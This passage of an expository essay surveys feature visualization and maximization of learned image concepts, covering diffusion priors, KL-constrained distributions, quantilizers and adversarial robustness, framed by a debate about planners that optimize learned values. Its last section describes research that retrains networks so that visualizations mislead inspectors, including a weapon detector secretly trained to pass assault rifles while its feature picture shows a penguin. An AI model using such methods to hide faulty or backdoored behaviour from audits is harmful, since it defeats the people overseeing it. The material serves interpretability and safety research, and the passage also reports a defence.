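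One of their targets was an AlexNet unit that three of them had earlier helped identify as a face detector. The search produced human faces and dog faces, but also things that barely resemble a face, such as the windows of a house, or what looks like green hair above a flesh-coloured patch. A learned prior makes such oddities look more natural without removing them from the concept.

### Guiding a diffusion model

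Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used a classifier to steer a diffusion model. They trained the classifier on noisy images as well, since it has to work at every stage between static and a finished picture. To make an image of class $y$, the method goes through these steps:

1. Begin with pure noise.
2. Let the diffusion model predict a slightly cleaner image. The prediction is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\Sigma$.
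3. Compute $g = \nabla_{x_t}\log p(y|x_t)$, the direction in which the classifier becomes more confident of $y$.
4. Shift the mean by $s\,\Sigma g$ and draw the next image from the shifted curve:

$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu + s\,\Sigma g,\; \Sigma).$$

5. Repeat until no noise is left.

The shift comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the diffusion model's bell curve by the classifier's probability. Over one small step, the logarithm of that probability is almost a straight line, and multiplying a bell curve by the exponential of a straight line moves the curve, here by $\Sigma g$. The scale $s$ is an extra control, and setting it above 1 roughly raises the classifier's probability to the power $s$, like the weight $w$ on the judge in the proposal to plan by sampling.

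Dhariwal and Nichol found that they could raise the scale tenfold without getting adversarial examples. The pictures became better examples of their class and less varied. This is good evidence for the claim, made by the defender of sampling, that a judge can be combined with a model of what is realistic without the judge's errors dominating the result.

Researchers usually measure the quality of pictures made with classifier guidance using another image classifier, so good scores are not conclusive. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) argues that such guidance can be interpreted as an adversarial attack on the guiding classifier, which raises doubts about these scores. It proposes an alternative without a classifier, which combines the predictions of a diffusion model that receives the label with those of one that doesn't, and still produces very realistic pictures. Another option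 is to guide with a robust classifier, and human raters clearly preferred the results in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022).

### The distribution closest to the prior

These methods all look for images that score highly and are still fairly ordinary. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this aim into an exact problem. Their method looks for a whole distribution of images $q$, whose average score must reach a required level $m$, and which should otherwise stay as close as possible to the distribution of natural images $p$. They measure closeness by *KL divergence*:

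$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_x q(x)\,\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

This is zero when the two distributions are the same. If $p$ is a fair coin and $q$ is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, it is about 0.37. It is infinite if $q$ gives any probability to something that has probability zero under $p$.

The solution has a simple form:

$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}.$$

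Here $s(x)$ is the score, $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and $\beta$ is however large it needs to be for the average score to equal $m$. To see why nothing does better, note that $\log(q_\beta/p) = \beta s - \log Z$. For any other distribution $q$, it follows that

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_q[s] - \log Z \;\ge\; \beta m - \log Z.$$

The inequality holds because a KL divergence is never negative and the average score of $q$ is at least $m$. Only $q_\beta$ reaches the lower bound.

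With $\beta = 0$ the formula equals the prior, and as $\beta$ grows the distribution concentrates on the highest-scoring images that have nonzero probability under the prior. The most probable image maximizes $s(x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log p(x)$, which is the penalized objective of the hand-made methods with the image's improbability as the penalty. Classifier guidance approximately samples from the same distribution, with $\log p(y|x)$ as the score and the guidance scale as $\beta$. Some methods of training language models also aim to produce this distribution.

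The divergence rises faster and faster as the average score increases. If the scores of natural images follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the formula moves the whole curve up by $\beta$, and the divergence is $\beta^2/2$. Raising the average by two standard deviations gives a divergence of 2, and raising it by four gives 8.

Zhou and colleagues compared their solution with a hard cutoff, which discards everything below a threshold and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. Their toy prior was four clusters of points at the corners of a square. A point's score depended only on its direction from the centre, rising from 0 toward one corner to 8 toward the opposite one, with an average of 4. They adjusted both methods to reach the same average score and measured how far each had moved from the prior in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities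 that two distributions assign to the same event.

| Average score | Hard cutoff | Exponential form |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

The exponential form was also more stable. Raising the required average from 7 to 7.08 changed the exponential form's distribution by 0.019 and the cutoff's by 0.035.

For a system that optimizes a learned value, the hard cutoff can be safer than the exponential form, even though it moves further from the prior. The hard cutoff is a quantilizer. At an average score of 7, it keeps the top 38% of the prior, so no point becomes more than about 2.6 times as likely as before. The exponential form has no such cap. It favours the highest scores most, and to reach the same average it must multiply their probability by more than 2.6. This does no harm in the toy example, because the score has no errors. But the cutoff is safer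 if the highest scores are mostly mistakes, as they were for the early image classifiers.

KL divergence also doesn't measure strangeness. If a prior contains 1,000 equally common classes and a method produces only one of them, the divergence is about 6.9, even though every picture could be an ordinary photograph. If static has a probability of one in a billion under the prior, and a method otherwise faithful to the prior produces it 1% of the time, the divergence is only about 0.15. A limit on KL divergence therefore works well against a system that produces strange things most of the time, but much less well against one that rarely does.

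### Results on DINOv3 and Stable Diffusion

Zhou and colleagues tested their method on DINOv3, an image model from Meta. They trained a variant of a sparse autoencoder on one of DINOv3's middle layers and used a diffusion model of ImageNet photographs as the prior. At each denoising step, the diffusion model estimates what the finished picture will look like. The method measures the latent's activation on this estimate and adjusts the noisy image to increase it. Because the estimate is a clean image, DINOv3 doesn't need to be retrained on noisy ones. The method stops making these adjustments whenever the activation passes a set level. The samples follow the exponential form only approximately, because an exact method would need, at every noise level, a correction that nobody knows how to compute directly.

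They compared it with MACO, which fixes the strength of every frequency, and with DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes Stable Diffusion produce activating images. They tuned each method to reach similar activations on 100 random latents. Four people and two AI models then rated sets of four pictures from 1 to 4 on how clearly the pictures shared a concept, without knowing which method had made them.

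| Method | Average activation | Automatic quality score (QualiCLIP) | Human rating | GPT-5.4 rating | Gemini rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| Zhou and colleagues' method | 16.2 | 0.58 | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

Every rater preferred the new method, but by very different margins. One rater gave MACO an average of 2.77 and the new method 2.90, while another gave them 1.02 and 3.57. The ratings also measure only how clear a concept is. The latents have no known correct meaning, so a clear picture could still be misleading.

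The choice of target also affected the scores. GPT-5.4's scores averaged 2.90 for pictures of latents and 2.24 for pictures of single units, which agrees with what Szokalski and Modrzejewski saw inside Stable Diffusion.

In a diffusion model, the same latent may do different things early and late in denoising, so Szokalski and Modrzejewski recorded when each latent was most often active and made separate pictures for up to three of those stages. For a latent that responds to human figures, the pictures for two stages showed clear figures. The third stage produced plain images much like the starting picture, and the activation reached only 1.8. The highest activation, 6.7, came at the stage where the latent was active least often of the three.

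The results for their raw units show that a high activation does not indicate a good picture. One unit's activation normally reached between 3 and 5, but the search raised it to 14.3 with a mixture of animal parts. The search worked as intended, and the prior that supplied the starting picture did not prevent it from reaching a strange maximum.

### What came from the concept and what came from the prior

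In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues warn that a powerful prior makes it harder to tell whether something in an image came from the prior or from the target network. One way to find out is to test different target networks with the same prior.

In 2016, the team behind the generator search trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 normal ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies of them. They cut the copies into quarters and shuffled the pieces for one classifier, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the copies for the third. The same generator then produced cut-up, wrongly coloured or blurry objects for the altered classes, and mostly normal ones for the rest. The generator had learned from ordinary photographs, so these defects must have come from the classifiers.

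The team ran a further test that showed why some pictures lacked a whole object. Only 2% of the "school bus" photographs had the bus in a standard view. When the team put those photographs in a separate class and retrained the network, the search produced whole buses, with wheels and windows, for the new class.

The method can expose a mistake in a concept. In the survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe a search for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The resulting images showed branches but no birds. The team then erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird.

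With a learned prior, even a poor classifier can yield recognizable pictures, so someone who saw only the pictures could easily overestimate it. Nguyen and colleagues trained one classifier on only a tenth of the ImageNet photographs. It classified just 20% of new photographs correctly, compared with 57% for the fully trained network, yet its pictures were still recognizable, though worse. The team also chose the search settings that gave the best-looking pictures, and found no correlation between how recognizable a picture was and how strongly it activated its unit.

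The pictures also got worse when the target network had a different design from CaffeNet, even though the other networks were more accurate. The generator had learned to reverse CaffeNet's features, which may have suited it to CaffeNet. A poor picture may therefore result from a poor fit between the prior and the network, so it is weak evidence about what the network has learned.

Zhou and colleagues guided the diffusion model with a DINOv3 latent and, at the same time, with a CLIP score for a caption about a great white shark. The latent's activation stayed between 16 and 18 while the CLIP score rose from about 4 to about 41, and the content of the pictures changed completely. Very different images can therefore activate a latent equally strongly. The caption determined which of them appeared in this experiment, a role the prior plays in ordinary use.

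### What the prior puts out of reach

Staying close to ordinary images also limits the score. Zhou and colleagues measured this for a latent that seems to respond to heart shapes. Without guidance, its average activation was about 0.001. They generated 2,000 pictures at each of three guidance strengths and measured how far each set was from unguided pictures, on a scale where two unguided sets differ by 0.32. The sets with average activations of 6.2, 10.3 and 16.2 had distances of 29.7, 49.5 and 64.7. Some of this distance is harmless, since any set of heart pictures would differ from a set of pictures of all kinds.

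More guidance can also change what a concept appears to mean. At low activations, one latent produced green surfaces with white lines, like a tennis court. At high activations, the pictures always contained a tennis ball, and the court often disappeared. The latent responds to both, but a search for the highest activation would keep only the ball.

If the constraint is too narrow, the search may never reach a high score. Zhou and colleagues tried a method that searches only prompts made of real words. On one latent, its best image reached an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. Few words describe exactly what such a latent responds to, so the prompts could not make the generator produce it.

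Soares's side expected something similar for any result missing from the training data. One defender proposed testing this by using a classifier to guide a diffusion model that had not been trained on any faces. The defender predicted that good faces would be very fiddly or impossible to get, and that the results would tend to look nightmarish.

The exponential form shows why this could happen. Each image's prior probability is multiplied by $e^{\beta s}$, where $s$ is its score. Suppose a face scores 10, a distorted near-face scores 9, and an ordinary picture without a face scores 0. A prior that has learned from faces might give the real face a probability of $e^{-5}$ and the distorted one $e^{-20}$, so the real face is more likely at every $\beta$. A prior that has learned from no faces might give the real face only $e^{-30}$ and the distorted one still $e^{-20}$. At $\beta = 5$, the distorted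 face is then about 150 times as likely as the real one, and both are far more likely than the ordinary picture. The real face becomes more likely than the distorted one only when $\beta$ is above 10, where the judge's errors also count for much more. If the judge scores the distorted face higher, the real one stays less likely under this prior at every $\beta$. And if a prior gives real faces a probability of exactly zero, no amount of guidance can produce one.

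The closest experiments had mixed results. The generator in the 2016 work was trained only on ImageNet, which is mostly pictures of objects. When guided by a classifier of places, it produced realistic images of alleys and hotel rooms, although neither was among its training classes. With a classifier of human activities, its images were decent but less sharp. It did poorly on units that respond to human and animal faces.

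Nguyen and colleagues then replaced the classifier with a network that writes captions. The search produced reasonable pictures for many captions, including red and blue cars, but failed for "people" and "giraffe", which were not among the generator's training categories. Some results were fooling images, which got high caption scores even though no person could recognize them. This is close to what Soares's defender predicted, but the team gave other possible reasons for the failures: the captioning network was easy to fool, a caption of 10 to 15 words can pull the image in conflicting directions, and the gradient had to pass through many layers. The generator was also far weaker than the diffusion models of 2022.

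Zhou and colleagues replaced their ImageNet prior with a diffusion model trained only on 70,000 pictures of faces, and used it to visualize the same 100 latents. The automatic quality score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, still above MACO's 0.42, and a second quality score hardly changed. One would expect a larger drop if a prior could produce only what it was trained on. But both scores measure how good a picture looks, and a clean, face-like picture could score well without making the latent's meaning any clearer.

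Priors can go beyond their training data by combining familiar parts. When Nguyen and colleagues searched for an image that activated both "gazelle" and "brambling", a small songbird, they got a brambling with a gazelle's horns. The shuffled and miscoloured objects are further examples. Alleys and hotel rooms may have been easy for the same reason, since walls, beds and windows are common in ImageNet photographs. The prediction about faces is most plausible for things with few familiar parts, or whose parts have to fit together precisely.

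Fort and Whitaker's stack of layers is a weaker prior. It uses no photographs, so no subject can be missing from it, but its pictures are less realistic and it relies more on the judge. Getting results unlike the training data requires loosening the prior in some way like this, and then using a judge that can tell good new results from bad ones without the prior's help.

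## Whether robust training makes a concept safe to maximize

Constraints and priors keep the search away from a classifier's errors but don't remove them. If better training could remove them, a search without constraints or priors might find a recognizable picture, and Soares's challenge would be much weaker. Nguyen's group tried this in 2014 by adding a class for fooling images, with little success on digits. Researchers have since done much better with *adversarial training*, in which a network is trained to correctly classify inputs that are altered throughout training to fool it.

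### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ to reduce its average loss $L$, a measure of how wrong its answers are. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst nearby version of each image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Bigr].$$

Here $y$ is the correct label of image $x$, and $\Delta$ is the set of changes that the attacker may make. In practice the computer alternates between attacking and learning:

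1. Take a batch of training images and add a small random change to each.
2. Follow the gradient for a few steps, often seven, in the direction that makes the network's answer more wrong. After each step, shrink any change that exceeds the limit.
3. Adjust the weights so that the network gives the altered images their correct labels, and move on to the next batch.

Researchers usually limit either the change in each pixel value, for example to 8/255 of the range from black to white, or the total length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the values. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a length of 3 spread evenly changes each value by about 2/255. People barely notice such changes, so the label shouldn't depend on them.

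Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explain why this alters what a network learns. Suppose there are two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$. A feature $f$ is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed change:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Bigr] > 0.$$

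A useful feature that fails the second test is *non-robust*. Ordinary training does not favor ears over a faint texture if both predict the label equally well. In adversarial training, the attacker can reverse the texture, so relying on it increases the loss.

Ilyas and colleagues demonstrated non-robust features with CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They altered each photograph almost invisibly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, most of the new labels were wrong. But a new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every image of one class got the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible features would misclassify ordinary photographs. The network trained on these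 images still classified 43.7% correctly, so the nearly invisible changes must have contained real information about the classes.

Some of the static from unconstrained searches may therefore consist of patterns that predict the label in photographs but mean nothing to people. This can't be true of all of it, since Ilyas and colleagues mention that Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also questions whether non-robust features are useful, because the experiments extracted them from supervised models, which learn from labels.

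Ilyas and colleagues also solved a simple case mathematically. The two classes are bell curves with averages $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The ordinary classifier scores an input with the weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Adversarial training replaces $\Sigma$ with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is smaller for stronger attacks. Suppose an input has two numbers. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a variance of 1. The second averages only 0.1 and −0.1, but its variance is just 0.0025, which makes it the more reliable clue. The ordinary weights are $(1, 40)$, and the classifier is right 98.7% of the time. With $\lambda = 1$, the robust weights are about $(0.38, 0.10)$, and accuracy falls to 85%. If an attacker can then change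 each input by a length of 0.2, the ordinary classifier's accuracy drops to 9% and the robust one's only to 79%.

The gradient of each score is its weights. Gradient ascent on the ordinary score therefore changes almost only the faint second number, while gradient ascent on the robust score mostly changes the first.

### Plain maximization on robust classifiers

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested this on real images. They trained a standard network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet to resist adversarial changes to the image of length up to 3. Then they maximized a class's score by gradient ascent on the pixels, without a smoothness penalty, random transformations or a generator. This produced recognizable objects, and randomly chosen samples looked varied and fairly realistic. The classifier labelled only 45% of ordinary photographs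 correctly.

The starting image gave the search some help. Santurkar and colleagues drew it from a normal distribution fitted to photographs of the target class, which gives a blurry image with roughly the right colours and layout. But the search also turned photographs of other things into the target class. In one such test, they used a model trained on a simplified ImageNet with nine broad classes to resist changes of length up to 3.5, and let the search change the image by up to 300. Two images of that size can be at most 388 apart, so the limit excluded very little.

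Two standard measures of image quality gave opposite rankings of Santurkar and colleagues' ImageNet pictures and those of BigGAN, a leading generator at the time. The Inception Score, which is higher when another classifier labels the pictures confidently, was 259 for their pictures and 233 for BigGAN's. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated pictures with real photographs and is lower for better pictures, was 36.0 for theirs and 7.4 for BigGAN's. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other classifiers too and could have inflated the Inception Score. A person can recognize the object, but the pictures as a whole are quite unlike photographs.

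In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues also maximized single units in the layer just before the output of robust networks. Maximizing a given unit produced the same recognizable feature, such as stripes, whether the search began from noise or from a photograph. The feature also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most, so it wasn't merely a product of the search. In an ordinary network, the same search produced images that mostly looked meaningless.

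Engstrom and colleagues see this as an advantage over constraining the search, because constraints can obscure what came from the network. Ilyas and colleagues go further and argue that as long as a network relies on patterns people can't see, no picture of what it responds to can be both faithful and understandable. In their view, researchers who want both have to change how the network is trained.

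Adversarial training isn't the only kind of robust training that works. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, used *randomized smoothing*, which averages a network's answers over many noisy copies of an image. One can prove that the averaged answer stays the same within some distance of the image. Starting from an image $x_0$, they looked for

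$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x-x_0\|\le 40}\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\bigl[S_t(x+z)\bigr],$$

where $S_t$ is the logit of the target class and $z$ is random noise. The results resembled the target class, though often without overall coherence: a picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes. With more noise the search tended to paint one whole object, and with less it scattered parts around the image.

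This is the objective Olah and colleagues used, except that it averages over added noise instead of random shifts and rotations. One could equally well treat the averaging as part of the classifier or as part of the search. Kaur and colleagues had also trained their network on noisy images, so their result combines a repaired concept with a constrained search.

Robust training has a similar effect on networks that label every pixel instead of the whole image. *Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (Sandoval-Segura, 2022) used robustly trained networks of this kind to fill in missing parts of photographs plausibly.

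### Whether readable gradients bring robustness

If following a network's gradient adds features that people recognize, researchers call the gradient perceptually aligned. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained for this property directly, without showing the network any attacked images. They added a term to the loss that rewards the network when its gradient for each class $t$ points in a chosen direction $g_t$:

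$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda\sum_{t}\bigl(1 - \cos(\nabla_x f_t(x),\, g_t(x))\bigr).$$

Their best source of directions was a diffusion model. By Bayes' rule, the direction that makes class $t$ more probable is the gradient of $\log p(x|t)$ minus the gradient of $\log p(x)$, and a diffusion model can estimate both. The table shows the accuracy of one type of network on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained version was trained against changes of length 0.5.

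| Training | No attack | Attack of length 0.5 | Attack of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradients matched to a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 30.4% |
| Adversarial | 86.8% | 60.8% | 18.8% |

Training a network for readable gradients made it considerably more robust, and it withstood attacks larger than those used in adversarial training better than an adversarially trained network did. Even crude target directions worked. When Ganz and colleagues trained each gradient to point toward one arbitrary photograph of the class, accuracy under the smaller attack was still 46.6%. Putting more weight on the extra term made the gradients more readable and the network more robust.

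A network can have readable gradients and very little robustness. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to resist changes of at most 1/255 to each pixel value. It classified 90.95% of ordinary images correctly, almost the same accuracy as a normally trained network. Larger attacks turned images of cats into recognizable dogs and images of frogs into recognizable deer, but the classifier's accuracy under an attack of 8/255 was 4.5%.

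These results are compatible if a network's gradients become readable well before the network becomes hard to fool. A recognizable picture is therefore weak evidence that a concept would withstand a determined search for its errors, since an attacker could fool this classifier on nearly every image.

### Ignoring changes that leave the natural images

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) propose an explanation for these effects of robust training. Natural images can be pictured as a thin, curved surface in the space of all possible images. Some small changes to a photograph move it along the surface to another natural image, while others, such as adding static, move it off the surface. In their account, gradients become readable when a network is much less sensitive to changes off the surface than to changes along it.

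The mathematics is short. Let $g$ be the gradient of a score $f$ at a natural image $x$, and let $g_{\text{off}}$ be the part of it that points off the surface. Add a small random change $u$, whose part off the surface is $u_{\text{off}}$. The score changes by about $g\cdot u$, so

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\bigr]} \;\approx\; \frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}.$$

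The left side is the share of the network's sensitivity due to changes off the surface, and the right side is the share of the gradient that points off the surface. So if the network is insensitive to changes off the surface, a search that follows the gradient initially moves toward other natural images.

Srinivas and colleagues suggest why robust training would favour the surface even though it treats all directions alike. A network has to remain sensitive to some changes along the surface to tell cats from dogs, but it can become less sensitive off the surface without making more errors on its training images.

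Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this. With mild robust training, the networks became less sensitive off the surface but kept nearly all their sensitivity along it. With much stronger training, sensitivity along the surface also fell, and accuracy fell steeply. The gradients most resembled those of a diffusion model when the training strength was in between. Too much robustness can therefore make a network insensitive to changes that should alter its answer.

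Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training leads to this pattern. The equation also applies only to small changes from a natural image. Since the surface is curved, a long step in a straight line along it eventually leaves the surface, and the equation doesn't describe the gradient there.

### Robust classifiers as guides

The same gradients can steer a diffusion model. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* points out that an ordinary classifier's gradients can be changed arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy or training loss, so there is little reason to trust them as a guide. The paper instead guides the model with a classifier trained on noisy images with an adversarial change added to the noise.

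The gains were modest. On ImageNet, the diffusion model had an FID (lower is better) of 5.91 without guidance, 2.97 with an ordinary classifier and 2.85 with the robust one. Replacing the ordinary classifier with the robust one raised the share of generated pictures that resembled real photographs from 78% to 82%, but slightly reduced their variety. In 61.5% of 200 pairs of pictures, most raters who stated a preference chose the robust classifier's version, and in 31.5% most chose the ordinary one's. The robust classifier probably has little left to improve because the diffusion model already steers the search away from most of an ordinary classifier's errors. Robust training makes far more difference when the search has no prior.

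### How far the repair goes

Robust classifiers still make many errors under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of them, all from the public leaderboard RobustBench, with normally trained networks of the same or a similar design. The table gives averages, and its last column shows how many percentage points of accuracy without an attack the robust classifiers lose compared with the normally trained networks.

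| Test and size of attack | No attack | Under attack | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, length 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

These averages include models from as early as 2018. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison classifies 93.6% of images correctly without an attack and 75.3% under the 8/255 attack, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5% without one. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that Swin-L, a strong robust model, scores 79.7% on a sample of ImageNet without an attack and 62.3% under one. Changes that people can barely see thus cause these two robust models to misclassify an additional 17 or 18 of every 100 images.

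Maximization also moves the input much farther than the training attacks do. Santurkar's group trained against changes of length 3 and searched to a distance of 40. The training objective doesn't require sensible scores at that distance, and the networks in Ganz's table lost much of their accuracy when the attack only doubled in length. It is therefore surprising that long searches produce recognizable objects at all.

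One explanation is that robust training corrects the direction of the gradient better than the size of the score. An attack on a robust network might add faint traces of a real dog to a photograph of a cat, which could change the network's answer long before a person would see a dog. In a longer search, the traces would grow into a dog. The two-number example behaves similarly. After a search of length 10 from zero, the robust weights give an input of about $(9.7, 2.4)$. The search has mostly changed the visible number, as one would want, but the faint number is still 46 standard deviations above the average for its class, compared with 198 for the ordinary weights.

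Reznik and colleagues looked for errors that would be obvious to people. For pairs drawn from four robust ImageNet classifiers, they searched BigGAN's inputs for images that the two classifiers confidently assigned to different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for each of 1,008 images. Each classifier agreed with the individual choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority choice of other participants matched them 85% to 87% of the time.

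The figure of about half is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it seems, because the average over the four had to be 50%. Whichever class a person chose, exactly one of the two classifiers had chosen it too. The experiment does show that no classifier was clearly better than the rest, and that a search can find images that are clear to people but that a robust classifier confidently misclassifies. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that had no part in making the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

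BigGAN's prior kept these images fairly natural. Reznik and colleagues also describe earlier work on small images in which the search changed pixels directly. When searching for images that two robust models would classify differently, this method often produced pictures that people couldn't recognize as anything, much like the fooling images of 2014.

### Repairing the concept or constraining the search

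Robust training supports Grace's side more strongly than constraints on the search did. MACO's constraints made images look more natural but lowered their scores. With a robust classifier, a search without those constraints moves toward recognizable objects. However, robust training makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary photographs, while constraints don't affect its accuracy. The strict form of Soares's challenge remains unanswered, because these searches usually stopped after 60 to 500 steps and nobody knows what a robust classifier's highest-scoring image looks like.

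Robust training isn't necessary for a recognizable result, since Direct Ascent Synthesis gets one from ordinary CLIP models by changing only the search. Robust training and constraints on the search also work well together, as robust guidance of diffusion models shows. But robust training has the advantage of improving every search that uses the concept, including searches its designers didn't foresee, whereas a constraint has to be added to each search.

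Robust training depends on knowing which changes to an input shouldn't matter. Ideally the attacker could make any change that wouldn't alter a person's answer, but Ganz and colleagues note that nobody can define that set rigorously. For images, small changes to pixels are a convenient substitute, but it is hard to think of an equally convenient one for plans.

Robust training also can't remove a wrong feature that survives small changes to the pixels. Santurkar and colleagues trained a robust classifier only to tell horses from zebras, and it appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky. Training against a stronger attacker would not fix this, because no small change to the pixels can remove a blue sky. The researchers expect richer training data to prevent such mistakes.

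## Whether a recognizable maximum shows that the concept is right

When a search produces a convincing picture of a pepper or a horse, whether we can infer that the network has the right concept depends on how closely its behaviour at the maximum is tied to its behaviour on ordinary inputs. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cautiously read the exaggerated features in their pictures of cars and horses as "suggesting a degree of alignment".

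### Networks altered to give misleading pictures

An engineer can break that tie on purpose. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, did so in Inception-V1, the classifier that Olah's group had visualized. In their example, one unit, $F$, responds to feathers and another, $D$, to doughnuts. They trained a small detector $E$ that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from any stage of a visualization search. The detector was right 99.5% of the time, because the images in such a search never look much like photographs. They then built a new unit:

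$$A = \max(0,\; D - kE) + \max\bigl(0,\; F - k(1-E)\bigr),$$

where $k$ is larger than any activation. For a photograph, $E$ is 1, so the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$. During a search, $E$ is 0 and $A$ equals $D$. The unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but a search for its maximum draws a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues did this to every output unit, giving each one another unit's picture, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make a unit's picture resemble the Mona Lisa.

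Their other method needs no detector. They added an extra term to each of the 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50, with a large negative offset that kept the term at zero for every activation they had recorded on photographs. The search pushes activations well past that recorded range, where the extra term dominates. All 512 units then gave nearly the same picture, while the network's accuracy did not change. This is a deliberately constructed case of extremal Goodhart, since the altered units differ from the originals only at extreme values.

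Unaltered models also have the gap that this method exploits. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes using a model that predicts brain activity to search for the image with the strongest predicted response in a face-selective brain area. The resulting image looked somewhat like a face, and its predicted response was about four times as strong as that for a portrait photograph. The paper warns that this doesn't mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

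The doughnut is misleading about how unit $A$ handles photographs, but it correctly shows what that kind of search produces. This matters for a machine that maximizes a learned concept, because tests on ordinary cases would show that $A$ is a good feather detector, yet a planner that searched for its maximum in the same way would still make doughnuts. A good picture of the concept is some evidence that a similar search would turn out well, but much weaker evidence that the concept is accurate on ordinary cases.

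Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, changed the pictures without adding any parts to the network. They retrained it so that the activation forms a smooth hill along the route from the search's usual starting point to a chosen picture $q_t$:

$$f^*(q) = C - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\|q - q_t\|^2,$$

where $q$ is the current image and $C$ and $\gamma$ set the height and steepness of the hill. With steps of size $\epsilon$, each step of gradient ascent covers a fraction $\epsilon\gamma$ of the remaining distance to $q_t$. A second part of the training objective keeps the activations on photographs close to their old values. The hill only has to cover the usual route, so a search that starts elsewhere might find something quite different.

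In a ResNet-50, this made the pictures for the "wolf spider" unit show a Dalmatian's eyes and fur, and lowered the network's accuracy from 76.1% to 75.1%. The team also built a weapon detector on top of CLIP and deliberately trained it to classify assault rifles as harmless. An inspector could have discovered this fault by finding that an "assault rifle" feature contributed to the output "not a weapon". After the manipulation, the picture for that feature showed a penguin, although the feature still distinguished photographs of assault rifles from other photographs just as well as before.

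As a simple defence, Bareeva and colleagues suggest looking at the real photographs that activate a feature most. Judging by the overlap they report, about 91 of the top 100 photographs for the rifle feature were the same before and after the manipulation, and none showed a penguin. For the wolf spider unit, about 72 were the same, though the new top photograph showed a Dalmatian.

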